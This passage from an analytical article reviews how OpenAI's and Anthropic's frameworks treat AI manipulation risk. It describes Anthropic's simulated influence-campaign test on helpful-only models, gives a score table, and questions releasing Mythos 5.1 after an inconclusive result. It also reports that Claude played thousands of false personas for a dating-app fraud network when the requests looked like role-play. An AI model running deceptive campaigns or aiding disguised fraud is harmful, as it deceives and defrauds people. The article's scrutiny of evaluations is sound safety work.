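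These rules brought manipulation back into OpenAI's official documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI sets no levels for it, calls its approach exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework's description of the risk mentions influence operations and election interference, but not fraud against individuals.

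Monitoring does have an advantage over pre-release testing for assessing influence operations. The reach of the Russian campaign in Peru depended on journalists and a politician, and no test before release could have included them. But monitoring can't inform the decision to release a model, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI itself has published open models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, that people can run where OpenAI can't monitor their use.

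### Anthropic's inconclusive result

Anthropic also keeps two frameworks. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, has two. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

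Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign on simulated social media platforms. The campaign lasts several weeks and aims either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. The model can create accounts, publish posts and track how the posts perform, while the simulation bans accounts and limits how often they can post. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Each score is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level.

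| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive and released the model. It gave two reasons. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, while Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs.

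Both reasons are sound, and Anthropic deserves credit for testing ability separately from willingness and for publishing an awkward result. But the reasons show only that the test can't prove the model has crossed the threshold, not that it hasn't. In other areas, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, and Anthropic could have done the same here. That would have had serious drawbacks if the simulation greatly exaggerates what the model can do to real people, but nobody has measured whether it does.

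Anthropic reports, as a safeguard, that fully trained versions refused both campaigns, which openly broke its rules. This is useful evidence about users who state a harmful purpose, but much weaker evidence about users who disguise one, since Claude played thousands of false personas for the dating-app network when the instructions looked like ordinary role-play. A better test would include campaigns whose individual requests all look innocent.

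A test of influence campaigns also can't substitute for a test of fraud. It measures how well a model manages many accounts in public, while romance-baiting depends on gaining someone's trust in private and asking them for money. The rankings in Zaman and colleagues' study give little reason to expect a model's score on one to predict its score on the other.

Monitoring has so far revealed little about Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including scams and fraud. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or the Mythos class. Criminals may have found the strongest models too expensive or too well protected, or Anthropic may have missed such cases.
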